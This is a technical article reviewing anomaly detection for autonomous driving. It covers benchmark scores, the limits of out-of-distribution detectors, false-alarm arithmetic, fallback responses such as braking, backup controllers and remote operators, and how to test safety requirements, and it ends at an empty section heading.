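In tests for driving, the detector must mark the anomalous pixels in a street scene. The benchmark *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has an anomaly track and an obstacle track. The anomaly track contains 100 images, and any previously unseen object in them counts as an anomaly. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), these images came from the internet, while the benchmark's creators recorded the obstacle track themselves, with objects placed on the road ahead. In the obstacle track, only the road and the objects on it are scored. The true masks of the test images are secret in both tracks.

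Fishyscapes also has two parts. One uses 275 test images of small real obstacles from the older Lost and Found dataset (*Mask2Anomaly*, 2023). The other, Static, pastes foreign objects into ordinary street images and keeps 1,000 of the resulting images hidden for testing (*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, 2025). Another test set, RoadAnomaly, has only 60 images from the web.

The most recent comparison is in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, July 2026). The table gives average precision (in per cent), which summarises the precision of the flagged pixels over all thresholds.

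| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.1 | – |
| RbA (2023) | 90.9 | 91.8 | 85.4 | 70.8 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 74.8 |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 77.8 |

Detectors have improved greatly since 2022, but none has the best score in every column. PixOOD has the best score in two columns and trails far behind in another. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result on Lost and Found to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. A car maker that chose a detector by its score in one column could easily choose the wrong one for its roads.

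LARAD was designed to detect familiar objects in dangerous places, such as a traffic cone in the lane instead of on the verge. A detector that looks for unfamiliar textures may miss the cone. Mu and colleagues cut objects out of ordinary street images, pasted them onto the road in similar scenes and trained on more than 6,000 of these edited images. This raised average precision on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%. LARAD still raised false alarms for a carriage and for distant mountains, since nothing like them had appeared in its training scenes.

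Detectors with similar AUROCs can differ greatly in average precision on these tests because so few pixels are anomalous. On Lost and Found, an older method called SML had an AUROC of 0.97, almost the same as LARAD's, but its average precision was 36.6%, less than half of LARAD's.

The false-alarm rates also look better than they are, because a small percentage of an image can still be many pixels. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels, LARAD flags 2.51% of normal pixels in the anomaly track, which would be about 52,000 pixels in a 1,920 by 1,080 camera image. In the obstacle track, the rate is only 0.07%. If the road fills a quarter of the image, that is still about 360 false pixels per frame, more than the 100 that a distant crate might cover.

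A car has to find objects, but in a pixel score one large animal can outweigh dozens of small crates. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, therefore also compare methods by object, using an F1 score that falls with both missed and falsely reported objects. On the obstacle track, RbA had the highest pixel-level average precision (95.1%) but an F1 of only 57. A method listed as LR ranked sixth on pixels but first in F1, with 78. On Lost and Found, LR again had the highest F1, although it would have had to flag every normal pixel to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. It had evidently given some obstacle pixels its lowest possible score, perhaps at the edges of objects that it otherwise found.

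The simple scores perform poorly on road scenes. On the obstacle track, softmax confidence reached an average precision of 15.7%, Monte Carlo dropout 4.9% and an ensemble 1.1%. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports object-level F1 scores for softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance that were below 15 on the anomaly track and below 12 on the obstacle track. Mask2Anomaly, a specialised network, reached 69.8 on the obstacle track.

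Most of the leading methods were trained on examples of anomalies, usually everyday objects pasted into street scenes. Shoeb and colleagues isolated the effect of this training in a segmentation network built on DINOv2. Its average precision on the obstacle track was 42.7% when anomalies were scored by the entropy of its class probabilities, and 81.5% after further training with pasted objects. They worry that such training overfits to the objects shown, and they left Fishyscapes Static out of their review because its pasted test objects look too much like pasted training objects. This similarity is also a reason for caution about LARAD's 98.0% on Static.

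Text prompts have a similar problem, because they can only help with objects that someone thought to name. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that needs no retraining and reached 75.0% on Lost and Found when prompts named likely anomalies.

All these test sets are small. The obstacle track has 327 test images but only 31 different obstacles. Even if those 31 were a random sample of everything that falls onto roads, a detector that found every one could still miss up to 9% of obstacle types, at 95% confidence.

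Detectors have also become faster. LARAD processes 13.8 images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, while four earlier methods processed 2.7 to 5.5 on other hardware. Mu and colleagues have not yet adapted LARAD to the smaller computers in vehicles.

### Lidar has fewer tests

The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes lidar as promising for anomaly detection because it measures shape in detail and works without daylight. An object that rises from the road is an obstacle whatever its class. But distant objects return few points. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees vertically, a crate 50 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres high returns about ten points at 50 metres and two or three at 100 metres.

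According to the review, researchers usually evaluate lidar methods on KITTI, nuScenes (another driving dataset) or the CARLA simulator. The two real datasets were made for detecting ordinary road users, so researchers often create an "unknown" object by leaving one class, such as motorcycles, out of the training labels. This tests how a method handles unlabelled classes more than how it handles unusual shapes. Dedicated anomaly datasets now exist, including the 3D dataset *Spotting the Unexpected*, but lidar lacks the long record of comparable results that camera benchmarks have. High camera scores are therefore not evidence that a lidar monitor works equally well.

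### The case that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not close the remaining gaps, because the usual detectors do not measure whether an input is foreign. Feature methods, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images. Output methods, such as softmax confidence and energy, measure how unsure the model is about which known label to assign. Both can miss a foreign input that has ordinary features and that the model labels confidently.

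The cause is that training rewards a classifier only for learning what helps to separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs "truck" as confidently as real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

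Uncertainty can also mislead when a model is unsure about a normal input. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, for example a desk with a keyboard and a cup, but have only one label, and models are less sure about them. When Li and colleagues tested how well output methods separate these photographs from photographs of new classes, the methods reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of four networks to find out how much a better distance measure could improve detection. Each oracle was a linear classifier trained on labelled features of both normal and anomalous images, which no detector would have in practice. The oracles still could not distinguish many photographs of new classes from normal ones. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible because the features seem to lack the necessary information. That is slightly too strong, since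 a non-linear classifier, or one with access to earlier layers, might separate some of these images.

They also gave the Mahalanobis distance a smaller unfair advantage. They used the anomalies themselves to choose which of the main directions of variation in a network's features to keep, which raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that best exposed new ImageNet classes made the detector worse at finding textures and wildlife photographs, so engineers cannot know which directions to keep without knowing what the anomaly will be.

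### Which remedies did they test?

Combining a feature score with an output score helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere. When an anomalous input has the same features as a normal one, it also gets the same output, so combining the scores doesn't help. Training on known outliers or adding an "anything else" class worked mainly when later anomalies resembled the ones used in training.

Ensembles and related Bayesian methods measure how much plausible models disagree. More training data leave fewer plausible models, so disagreement shrinks even though anomalous objects remain just as common. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, adding normal training data made detection worse.

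Detection improved slowly as models got larger. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's error on new ImageNet classes was over 5%, and the best practical detector did considerably worse than the oracle.

A generative model seems more promising, because it estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution. But Bayes' rule shows that this is only part of what a detector needs:

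p(foreign | x) / p(normal | x) = [p(x | foreign) / p(x | normal)] × [p(foreign) / p(normal)]

A model of normal data supplies only p(x | normal), so a detector based on it can rank inputs wrongly. Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement. Normal values follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector ranks −3 as more anomalous than 2 because −3 is less probable under the normal curve. But 2 is about seven times as likely under the foreign curve as under the normal one, while −3 is about 3,000 times as likely under the normal curve. Even with a perfect model of normal data, the detector's AUROC is 0.86, while ranking higher values as more anomalous gives 0.92.

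Larger generative models of celebrity faces fitted the faces better, but their ability to detect CIFAR-10 photographs as anomalies stopped improving and eventually got worse. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet could accurately restore noisy pictures of textures it had never seen, so its restoration error did not show that the textures were unfamiliar.

### How far does the argument reach?

The usual scores are proxies, but they can still be useful. The DINOv2 results suggest that a model trained on very varied images learns features for many things outside its list of classes, including some that engineers never planned for. Part of that success may come from having seen similar images during training. This would be an advantage in a car, since a model that has seen deer can help to detect one, but it would also make the benchmark a weak test of how well the model detects objects that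 no one has seen before.

Training with pasted objects nearly doubled the average precision of Shoeb and colleagues' network on road obstacles it had not seen. This road benchmark result is stronger counter-evidence to the view that example anomalies cannot be representative. Li and colleagues apply that view to autonomous driving because each new anomaly is different. Training probably helped because the task is narrower than detecting everything foreign. Crates, tyres and animals differ greatly, but all of them interrupt the road surface, and a network can learn that from examples. LARAD, which uses a map of softmax uncertainty to direct its search, fits this explanation. When Mu and colleagues replaced the map with a blank one, average precision fell only from 94.1% to 93.3%, so most of LARAD's ability came from the rest of the trained network.

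Anomaly detectors' success with obstacles may not carry over to unusual situations such as a policeman's signal or a truck on its side, because these do not interrupt the road in the uniform way that obstacles do.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Zhen Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that an algorithm that sees only normal data cannot, in general, come close to the best possible detector for whatever anomalies turn up, however many examples it gets. Where normal and foreign inputs overlap, for instance, the right decision depends on how common each is at that point, which can't be learned from normal data alone. They also proved that learning is possible under stricter conditions, such as a finite set of possible inputs, no overlap and a sufficiently flexible model. The result rules out a universal detector, but not a good detector of debris on motorways, for which engineers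 can describe the likely anomalies.

### Finding foreign inputs is not finding errors

Guérin and colleagues tested how well OOD detection works as a safety monitor, which has to reject wrong outputs. They combined 27 sets of anomalies (new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks) with two network designs, for 54 scenarios. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejected every anomalous image and accepted every normal one.

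Even this ideal detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the scenarios with new classes, and it did worse with altered and attacked images. It also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

A perfect anomaly detector still misses the classifier's errors on normal images. Suppose a test contains 10,000 images of new classes, all of which the classifier must get wrong, and 10,000 normal images, of which it gets 700 wrong. The perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93%. On the road, anomalies are far rarer. If a component errs on 1% of normal frames and one frame in 10,000 is anomalous, there are about 100 errors on normal frames for every anomalous frame, and the perfect detector catches fewer than 1% of all errors.

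Not all of those ordinary errors would be dangerous, but they are easy to overlook. Bogdoll (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, looked for failures in real lidar data by comparing two models that had learned the same task in different ways. Where they disagreed, at least one had to be wrong. These disagreements revealed categories of failure, most often in situations that seemed normal.

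Which monitor looked best also depended on what the monitors had to detect. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across the 54 scenarios. The box monitor caught the largest share of the classifier's errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at detecting foreign images. A developer who consulted only a leaderboard for out-of-distribution detection could therefore choose a monitor that misses more of the classifier's errors.

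This weakens one of Li and colleagues' objections. They count it as a failure when a detector flags a normal but ambiguous photograph, but a safety monitor may be right to flag it because the model is more likely to be wrong about it. Their dog example remains a problem by either standard, because the model was both wrong and confident.

Guérin and colleagues also compared a simple box monitor fitted to all training images with one fitted only to the images the classifier got right. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no additional false alarms.

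### Setting a threshold without knowing the anomaly

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much the choice of threshold depends on knowing the anomaly in advance. They tested 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats each, again covering new classes, altered images and attacks. For each pair of monitor and threat, they tuned the threshold on four sets of data: normal images alone, normal images plus the actual threat, normal images plus the eight other threats, and all of these together.

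Thresholds tuned with examples of the actual threat worked best. Many published evaluations use settings tuned this way, so their results probably overstate how well a monitor would handle an unexpected threat.

Adding the other eight threats to the tuning data did not solve the problem. Even when the mixture included the actual threat, the others diluted it, and the threshold did no better than one tuned without that threat. The eight threats ranged from barely visible attacks to entirely new classes, and no single threshold suited them all. The team suggests that a narrower set, chosen after a safety analysis, might work better, but did not test this. When the actual threat is unknown, the team recommends tuning on normal data alone.

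What the tuning maximised mattered as well. The common F1 score led to a threshold that rejected every image in 116 of 864 experiments. The team therefore also tried the geometric mean:

g = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct outputs accepted)

A monitor can be scored by the geometric mean of the share of errors it rejects and the share of correct outputs it accepts. A monitor that rejects everything scores √(1 × 0) = 0, while one that rejects 80% of errors and accepts 90% of correct outputs scores √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85. Tuned thresholds score higher on this measure than the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of normal cases.

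Dang and colleagues ranked the approaches and tested whether the differences between them were due to chance, but neither result shows how large the differences were. The geometric mean also gives errors and correct outputs equal weight, however rare the errors are. Weighting them equally would produce far too many alarms on the road.

### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is anomalous, and a monitor detects 95% of anomalous frames with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 frames, it raises about 0.95 correct alarms and 500 false ones. Only about one alarm in 500 is real. In general, if π is the share of frames that are anomalous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

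share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The next table keeps the detection rate at 95% and lowers the false-alarm rate, for a camera that records ten frames a second.

| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 2 seconds |
| 1% | 0.9% | 10 seconds |
| 0.1% | 9% | 100 seconds |
| 0.01% | 49% | 17 minutes |

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 10,000, the same as the share of anomalies. Benchmarks that report results at a 5% false-alarm rate therefore test detectors at a setting that no car could use to trigger braking. A detector at that setting could still help engineers choose which recordings to look at, where a false alarm takes only a few seconds of someone's time.

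### What can filtering over time repair?

An obstacle stays in view for many frames, so a monitor can require several alarms in a row before it reacts. If errors in successive frames were independent, this would work very well. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of five false alarms in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. At ten frames a second, that would mean one false reaction about every 90 hours. An obstacle in view for five seconds would appear in 50 frames, and a monitor that detected it in 95% of frames would almost certainly raise five alarms in a row.

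But successive frames are nearly identical, so errors tend to repeat. LARAD's distant mountains would stay in view for minutes. Suppose the overall false-alarm rate is 5%, but a false alarm in one frame has a 90% chance of recurring in the next. A run of false alarms would then start every 20 seconds on average, and about two-thirds of the runs would last at least five frames. Even with the five-frame rule, the system would react falsely about every 30 seconds.

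Filtering can thus remove brief errors, such as those caused by a glint of sunlight or a burst of sensor noise, but not errors with a lasting cause in the scene or the model. The same applies to missed anomalies. If the model's features for a dog look like those for a cat in one frame, they will probably look that way in the next 50 frames too. Changes in distance and viewing angle may eventually make the features distinguishable, but the car will be closer to the dog by then.

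Waiting for five frames also delays the reaction by at least 0.4 seconds, and if the detector picks up a real obstacle only intermittently, it may never raise five alarms in a row.

To measure how well a filter works, evaluators need video in which people have marked the same unknown object from frame to frame, because they can't tell from results on single images how long a false alarm lasts. *A Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Tracking* provides two such datasets and tests how well methods detect unknown objects and follow them over time.

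## What should the system do when an anomaly is flagged?

A robot, such as a moving car, must always choose some action, even when its monitor has flagged the model behind that choice as unreliable (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*). That action can create a new hazard. For example, a delivery drone that lands because its object detector has become unreliable might come down on a busy road. Responses range from correcting the image to stopping the vehicle, and the stronger ones usually disturb other traffic more.

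### Repairing the image or the answer

The mildest response is to repair the input and run the model again. Ferreira and colleagues list networks that remove haze, water drops or noise, and others that fill in pixels lost to a damaged sensor. The system first has to identify the cause, since a network trained to remove haze will not remove raindrops. Filling in pixels is the riskiest of these repairs. If the missing pixels would have shown a pedestrian, the network may fill in plausible empty road instead, and the detector will then miss the pedestrian.

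The system can also keep the image and make the answer less specific. Suppose a classifier gives an object probabilities of 52% for "car", 45% for "truck" and 3% for "cyclist". Neither of the first two labels is reliable, but "vehicle" has a probability of 97%. The planner must then allow for both a truck's length and a car's acceleration. A less specific label helps little with a novel object, because all the probabilities may be wrong. If the model classifies a fallen ladder as a bicycle, the planner would still predict that a "road user" will move.

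Switching to another sensor works if the fault affects only one. If the sun blinds the camera, radar can still measure the distance to the car ahead, but it cannot read a traffic light. The planner therefore has to account for which abilities remain. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, a 2026 paper on backup systems, notes that the abilities required depend on whether the car will continue driving or only has to reach a safe stop.

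### Why is a simple backup controller hard to build?

The Simplex architecture is a well-known method from classical fault tolerance for handling an unreliable component. A complex controller does the normal work, and a simple one that engineers have verified takes over when necessary. Hodge and colleagues describe a version that calculates which states the system could reach in the near future and switches to the safety controller if any of them is unsafe.

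Switching to a simple backup controller works well when sensors directly measure what it needs. A controller that limits an aircraft's roll needs the roll angle, which an inertial sensor supplies. A car's backup controller needs the positions of the lane and any people, and often only a learned model can extract these from the images. If the backup uses the output that the monitor has rejected, it repeats the error. Ferreira and colleagues say this difficulty is why complex systems often fall back on a human driver or emergency braking.

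Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Perception Simplex* that a car can avoid a collision without knowing what an obstacle is, as long as it knows where it is. This makes the task simple enough for a safety layer that doesn't use machine learning. The layer uses geometry to separate lidar points on obstacles from points on the ground, then compares the obstacles with the learned detector's list. If the detector has missed something that the car could hit before stopping, the safety layer brakes.

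Because the method follows fixed geometric rules, the team could calculate the distance D within which it always detects obstacles of a given height. The car must be able to react and stop within that distance:

vL + v²/(2a) ≤ D

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here v is the speed, L the computing delay and a the braking deceleration. For obstacles at least 0.75 metres tall, with a delay of 0.01 seconds and braking at 7.5 m/s², the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), which implies a usable distance of about 21 metres. With a delay of half a second, the same formula gives 14.4 m/s (52 km/h).

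The team tested the obstacle detection on 16 scenes from Waymo's public dataset, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The team inspected the other 163 and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. It found no obstacle that the algorithm had missed. This is encouraging, but the team judged the disputed cases itself and the scenes were all in clear weather.

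A simple controller can prevent some collisions, but it cannot take over the whole driving task. The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away, so it excludes a child running into the road. Geometry is also not enough to interpret an officer's signal or to detect that the gap between two cones leads into a closed lane.

### How much distance does an alarm leave?

Slowing down requires less information than steering around something, and it leaves more time for every later response. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that needs half a second to confirm an anomaly would cover 10 metres in that time. Braking at 6 m/s² would then take v²/(2a) = 400/12, or another 33 metres, for a total of 43. At half the speed, the total would be 13 metres.

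A monitor that waits for more frames before triggering a stop causes fewer false stops but leaves less distance for stopping. The next table assumes ten frames a second and a monitor that starts 100 false alarms per 1,000 kilometres, each with a 90% chance of continuing from one frame to the next. The last column shows what happens if the monitor first flags a real obstacle 43.3 metres ahead and keeps flagging it.

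| Alarms in a row before braking | Delay | Stopping distance | False stops per 1,000 km | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 33 m | 100 | Stops in time |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 37 m | 81 | Stops in time |
| 6 | 0.5 s | 43 m | 59 | Just stops in time |
| 11 | 1.0 s | 53 m | 35 | 39 km/h |
| 21 | 2.0 s | 73 m | 12 | 68 km/h |

Waiting for 11 alarms instead of six prevents 24 false stops per 1,000 kilometres, but the car hits the obstacle at 39 km/h. For comparison, a monitor tested in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) averages its scores over five frames spanning 0.4 seconds, during which the car would travel 8 metres at its speed before braking.

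The car can brake gently when an anomaly is first flagged. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then brakes hard, it stops in 46 metres, compared with 53 if it waits that second before braking hard. If the alarm turns out to be false after that second, the car has lost only 2 m/s of speed.

Unnecessary hard braking is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind. If two cars travel at 20 m/s and can brake equally hard, but the driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds later, that driver needs a gap of at least 30 metres to avoid a collision. Following one second behind leaves only 20 metres.

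In 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox after two of its test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind. In 2022 the agency had begun examining Tesla's driver-assistance system after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking. Complaints are weaker evidence than crashes, and neither case shows what fraction of false stops leads to a collision. They do show that engineers must account for the harm a false alarm can cause.

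### Handing the problem to a person

A human driver can understand situations that the software cannot, but needs time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 40 metres in 2 seconds and 520 metres in 26.

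People can respond faster in an emergency, but they may have their hands on the wheel before they understand the scene. Handing over control therefore suits a limit the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway section, better than an obstacle 43 metres away. A robotaxi may have nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

Remote staff also need a working data connection and time to examine the scene. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that emergency crews work on a scale of seconds, and that contacting a remote operator delays them and adds to their work. The car must be somewhere it can safely wait before it asks for help. Even then, staff can give a wrong answer, as in the January school-bus case, or receive too many requests at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

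### Is stopping safe?

A minimal risk condition is a stable, usually stationary state that reduces the risk of a crash, and a minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that leads to it. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), stopping on the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk, while stopping in a motorway lane is generally unsafe because the surrounding traffic is so much faster. On slower streets, stopping in the lane is less dangerous.

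A car that pulls over after an anomaly is flagged may have to cross other lanes to reach the shoulder, which requires the perception that the monitor has just rejected. Braking in the lane requires less perception but leaves the car in a more dangerous place. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk". In an extreme example, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

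A stationary car can also harm people without any contact. Tandon and colleagues collected reports of about ten robotaxis that stopped together in traffic lanes in a San Francisco neighbourhood in 2023, and of several in Austin that pulled over in severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic. In 2026 a driverless car reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin. These cases come from news reports and public records, so they illustrate kinds of harm but can't be used to estimate how common those harms are.

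Sometimes driving on carefully is safer than stopping. Bogdoll used reinforcement learning, which trains software through rewards, to teach a simulated car when it may break a traffic rule because of a known anomaly. For example, the car might cross a solid line to pass a fallen tree. But a false alarm could then let the car break a rule for no reason.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

In April 2026, Aslam, Habib and colleagues at Clausthal University of Technology published *Connected Dependability Cage*, which describes a design that combines several of these responses. Several learned models each produce a list of objects. A "function monitor" compares the lists only within an area around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle and braking distance. If one model's output differs too much from the others', the system leaves it out and combines the rest.

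A separate anomaly monitor uses networks such as autoencoders to check whether the camera image resembles the training data. If the monitor raises an alarm, the system is designed to proceed as follows:

1. It switches from the learned models to a deterministic path, which groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.
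2. The car continues with restrictions, or carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre such as a controlled stop.
3. If the car cannot resolve the problem, a remote operator sees its camera and lidar data. The operator can change its driving mode, stop it, drive it remotely or send someone to the scene, and must confirm before the car resumes control.
4. The system records the sensor data so that engineers can use them to retrain the models.

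The team tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first test, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the way. The camera model classified it as a truck and the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle, so the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two models there was no majority, so the system could not have determined which one to exclude.

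In the second test, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car made an emergency stop. After the team retrained the perception model on the recording, the model recognised the person, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm or triggered a stop. This shows that recording and retraining can work, but not that the model would recognise a different person in another place. Without the alarm, the normal planning software has to stop the car.

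The tests produced no detection or false-alarm rates, and the team did not test the automatic switch to the deterministic path, which is the most important new part of the design. An earlier version, in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), could only stop the car, and its developers planned to let it steer around obstacles. Three years later, the reported tests still ended in emergency stops. The backup path also relies on lidar, so fog could weaken it at the same time as the learned models.

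Reusing the recordings also needs care, because retraining can fix one error and introduce another. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) suggests that a system could safely make some repairs by itself, such as adding a new danger area to the path planner and preparing training data. Both leave the perception model unchanged until engineers have tested a new version.

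### Keeping several ways out open

After an alarm, the Cage changes how the car perceives the scene. AESOP, a system presented in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024), changes how a robot moves while it decides what the alarm means. The researchers tested it mainly on drones.

An object detector turns the drone's camera image into a short description. A small language model converts the description into a vector, and the monitor measures how similar it is to vectors from earlier, uneventful flights. The detector and the small model together take about 0.05 seconds. If no earlier vector is similar, a large language model processes the description and either lets the drone continue or chooses a fallback, such as landing in a field.

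The large model may answer too late, so the planner calculates a path to each available fallback and requires all the paths to share an opening section that lasts as long as the model might need to answer. The drone follows this shared section while it waits, usually slowing down, and can still reach every fallback when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone will reach the chosen fallback if the model answers within the allowed time and the drone moves as predicted.

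AESOP reached the landing area chosen by the language model in all 500 simulated scenarios. A planner that kept a fallback available but ignored the language model's response delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that started planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. These figures measure only whether the drone could carry out the decision. In a separate test of the decisions themselves, which used written descriptions of anomalies, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

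AESOP also depends on its object detector. If the detector misses an obstacle, the description will leave it out and neither language model can respond to it. A geometric backup like the Cage's might catch that obstacle, so the two approaches could complement each other.

The method is difficult to transfer to a fast car. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, and the drone flew at about 2.5 m/s. On the drone's actual computer, cloud queries took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. A car at 20 m/s would travel 62 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 378 metres while waiting for GPT-4.

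Newer systems are much faster. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a language-based driving planner that makes about ten decisions a second, using ten reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) for each. That is enough to name a hazard but hardly enough to compare several responses. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that monitors that reason at greater length make only about one decision a second. *DRIFT* (2026) lets a car skip language reasoning entirely when time is short, without driving worse on a simulated benchmark.

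Another solution is to do the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), searches for safe landing places during normal flight, with each query taking about six seconds. It also uses a language model to list possible dangers, such as "high temperature", which takes 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, it takes 0.011 seconds to check a location against these dangers and 1.28 seconds to plan a route.

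A car at 20 m/s would still travel about 26 metres during that planning. FORTRESS is therefore more useful for deciding where to stop than whether to brake. A simpler rule would have to make the braking decision immediately. FORTRESS also plans only to fixed places, so it cannot yet plan a merge into moving traffic.

Preparing in advance improved speed more clearly than accuracy. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version of FORTRESS distinguished safe from unsafe situations with 90% accuracy, averaged across the two groups. A reasoning model queried on the spot reached 87%, and two other versions of FORTRESS reached 73% and 66%.

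## How can one test whether a component responds safely?

Benchmarks that report AUROC stop once the detector has produced its score. A safety test has to continue until the vehicle has slowed, stopped or driven on, because a correct alarm can come too late or trigger a dangerous manoeuvre. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the hazards and turn each one into a requirement that a test can fail.
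2. List the anomalies that could cause those hazards inside the operational design domain (ODD).
3. Inject each anomaly into normal data, a simulated drive or a staged scene.
4. Record whether the component's output was wrong, whether the monitor rejected it, and what the vehicle did next.
5. Work out how much the number of trials can prove.

### Turning hazards into requirements

SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians and runs only in a simulator, is one of the few examples for which every step is public. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its requirements, code, test results and safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. When the radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.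 The car brakes as hard as it can if the detection passes this check and a few common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian must be on the ground.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian. This "ghost braking" can be fatal too, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The autoencoder is there to prevent ghost braking, so when it rejects an image, the car does not brake. A false alarm from the autoencoder can therefore cause SMIRK to miss a pedestrian.

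The team derived numerical limits from these hazards. Within 80 metres, SMIRK must recognise pedestrians with 93% accuracy and make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. Another limit restricts misses that come close together. In 99% of all five-frame sequences, SMIRK may miss a pedestrian at most once. This matters because, at ten frames a second, seven misses in a row delay braking by 0.7 seconds, while seven scattered over 100 frames hardly matter.

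### Choosing the test cases

The list of anomalies should include corrupted data, known objects in unusual states, novel objects and invalid inputs, where these can occur inside the ODD. Including every combination of conditions soon makes the list too long. For SMIRK, the team varied a pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction, starting side and distance, as well as the car's speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. They reduced these to 25 scenarios with pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values at least once. But six appearances and five walking directions make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot contain them all. The published list contains 21 of the 30 and has no scenario in which the construction worker walks straight towards the car.

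Another approach is to look for cases that make the component fail. Sahu and Carlan borrow this idea from software testing, where a good test case is likely to reveal a defect. In their process, engineers choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of the ODD, and collect new samples wherever the test set falls short. They then check whether the component performs worse on the new samples, which would expose a weakness, and repeat the process with other measures. Performance dropped in both of their trials, one on stop signs and one on railway tracks.

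A test set built this way is good for finding faults but cannot show how often they occur, because engineers chose its samples for being difficult. If half of the images show snow, the test error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate in a city where it snows five days a year. Developers need a separate random sample from normal operation to estimate how often faults occur.

### Corrupting the images

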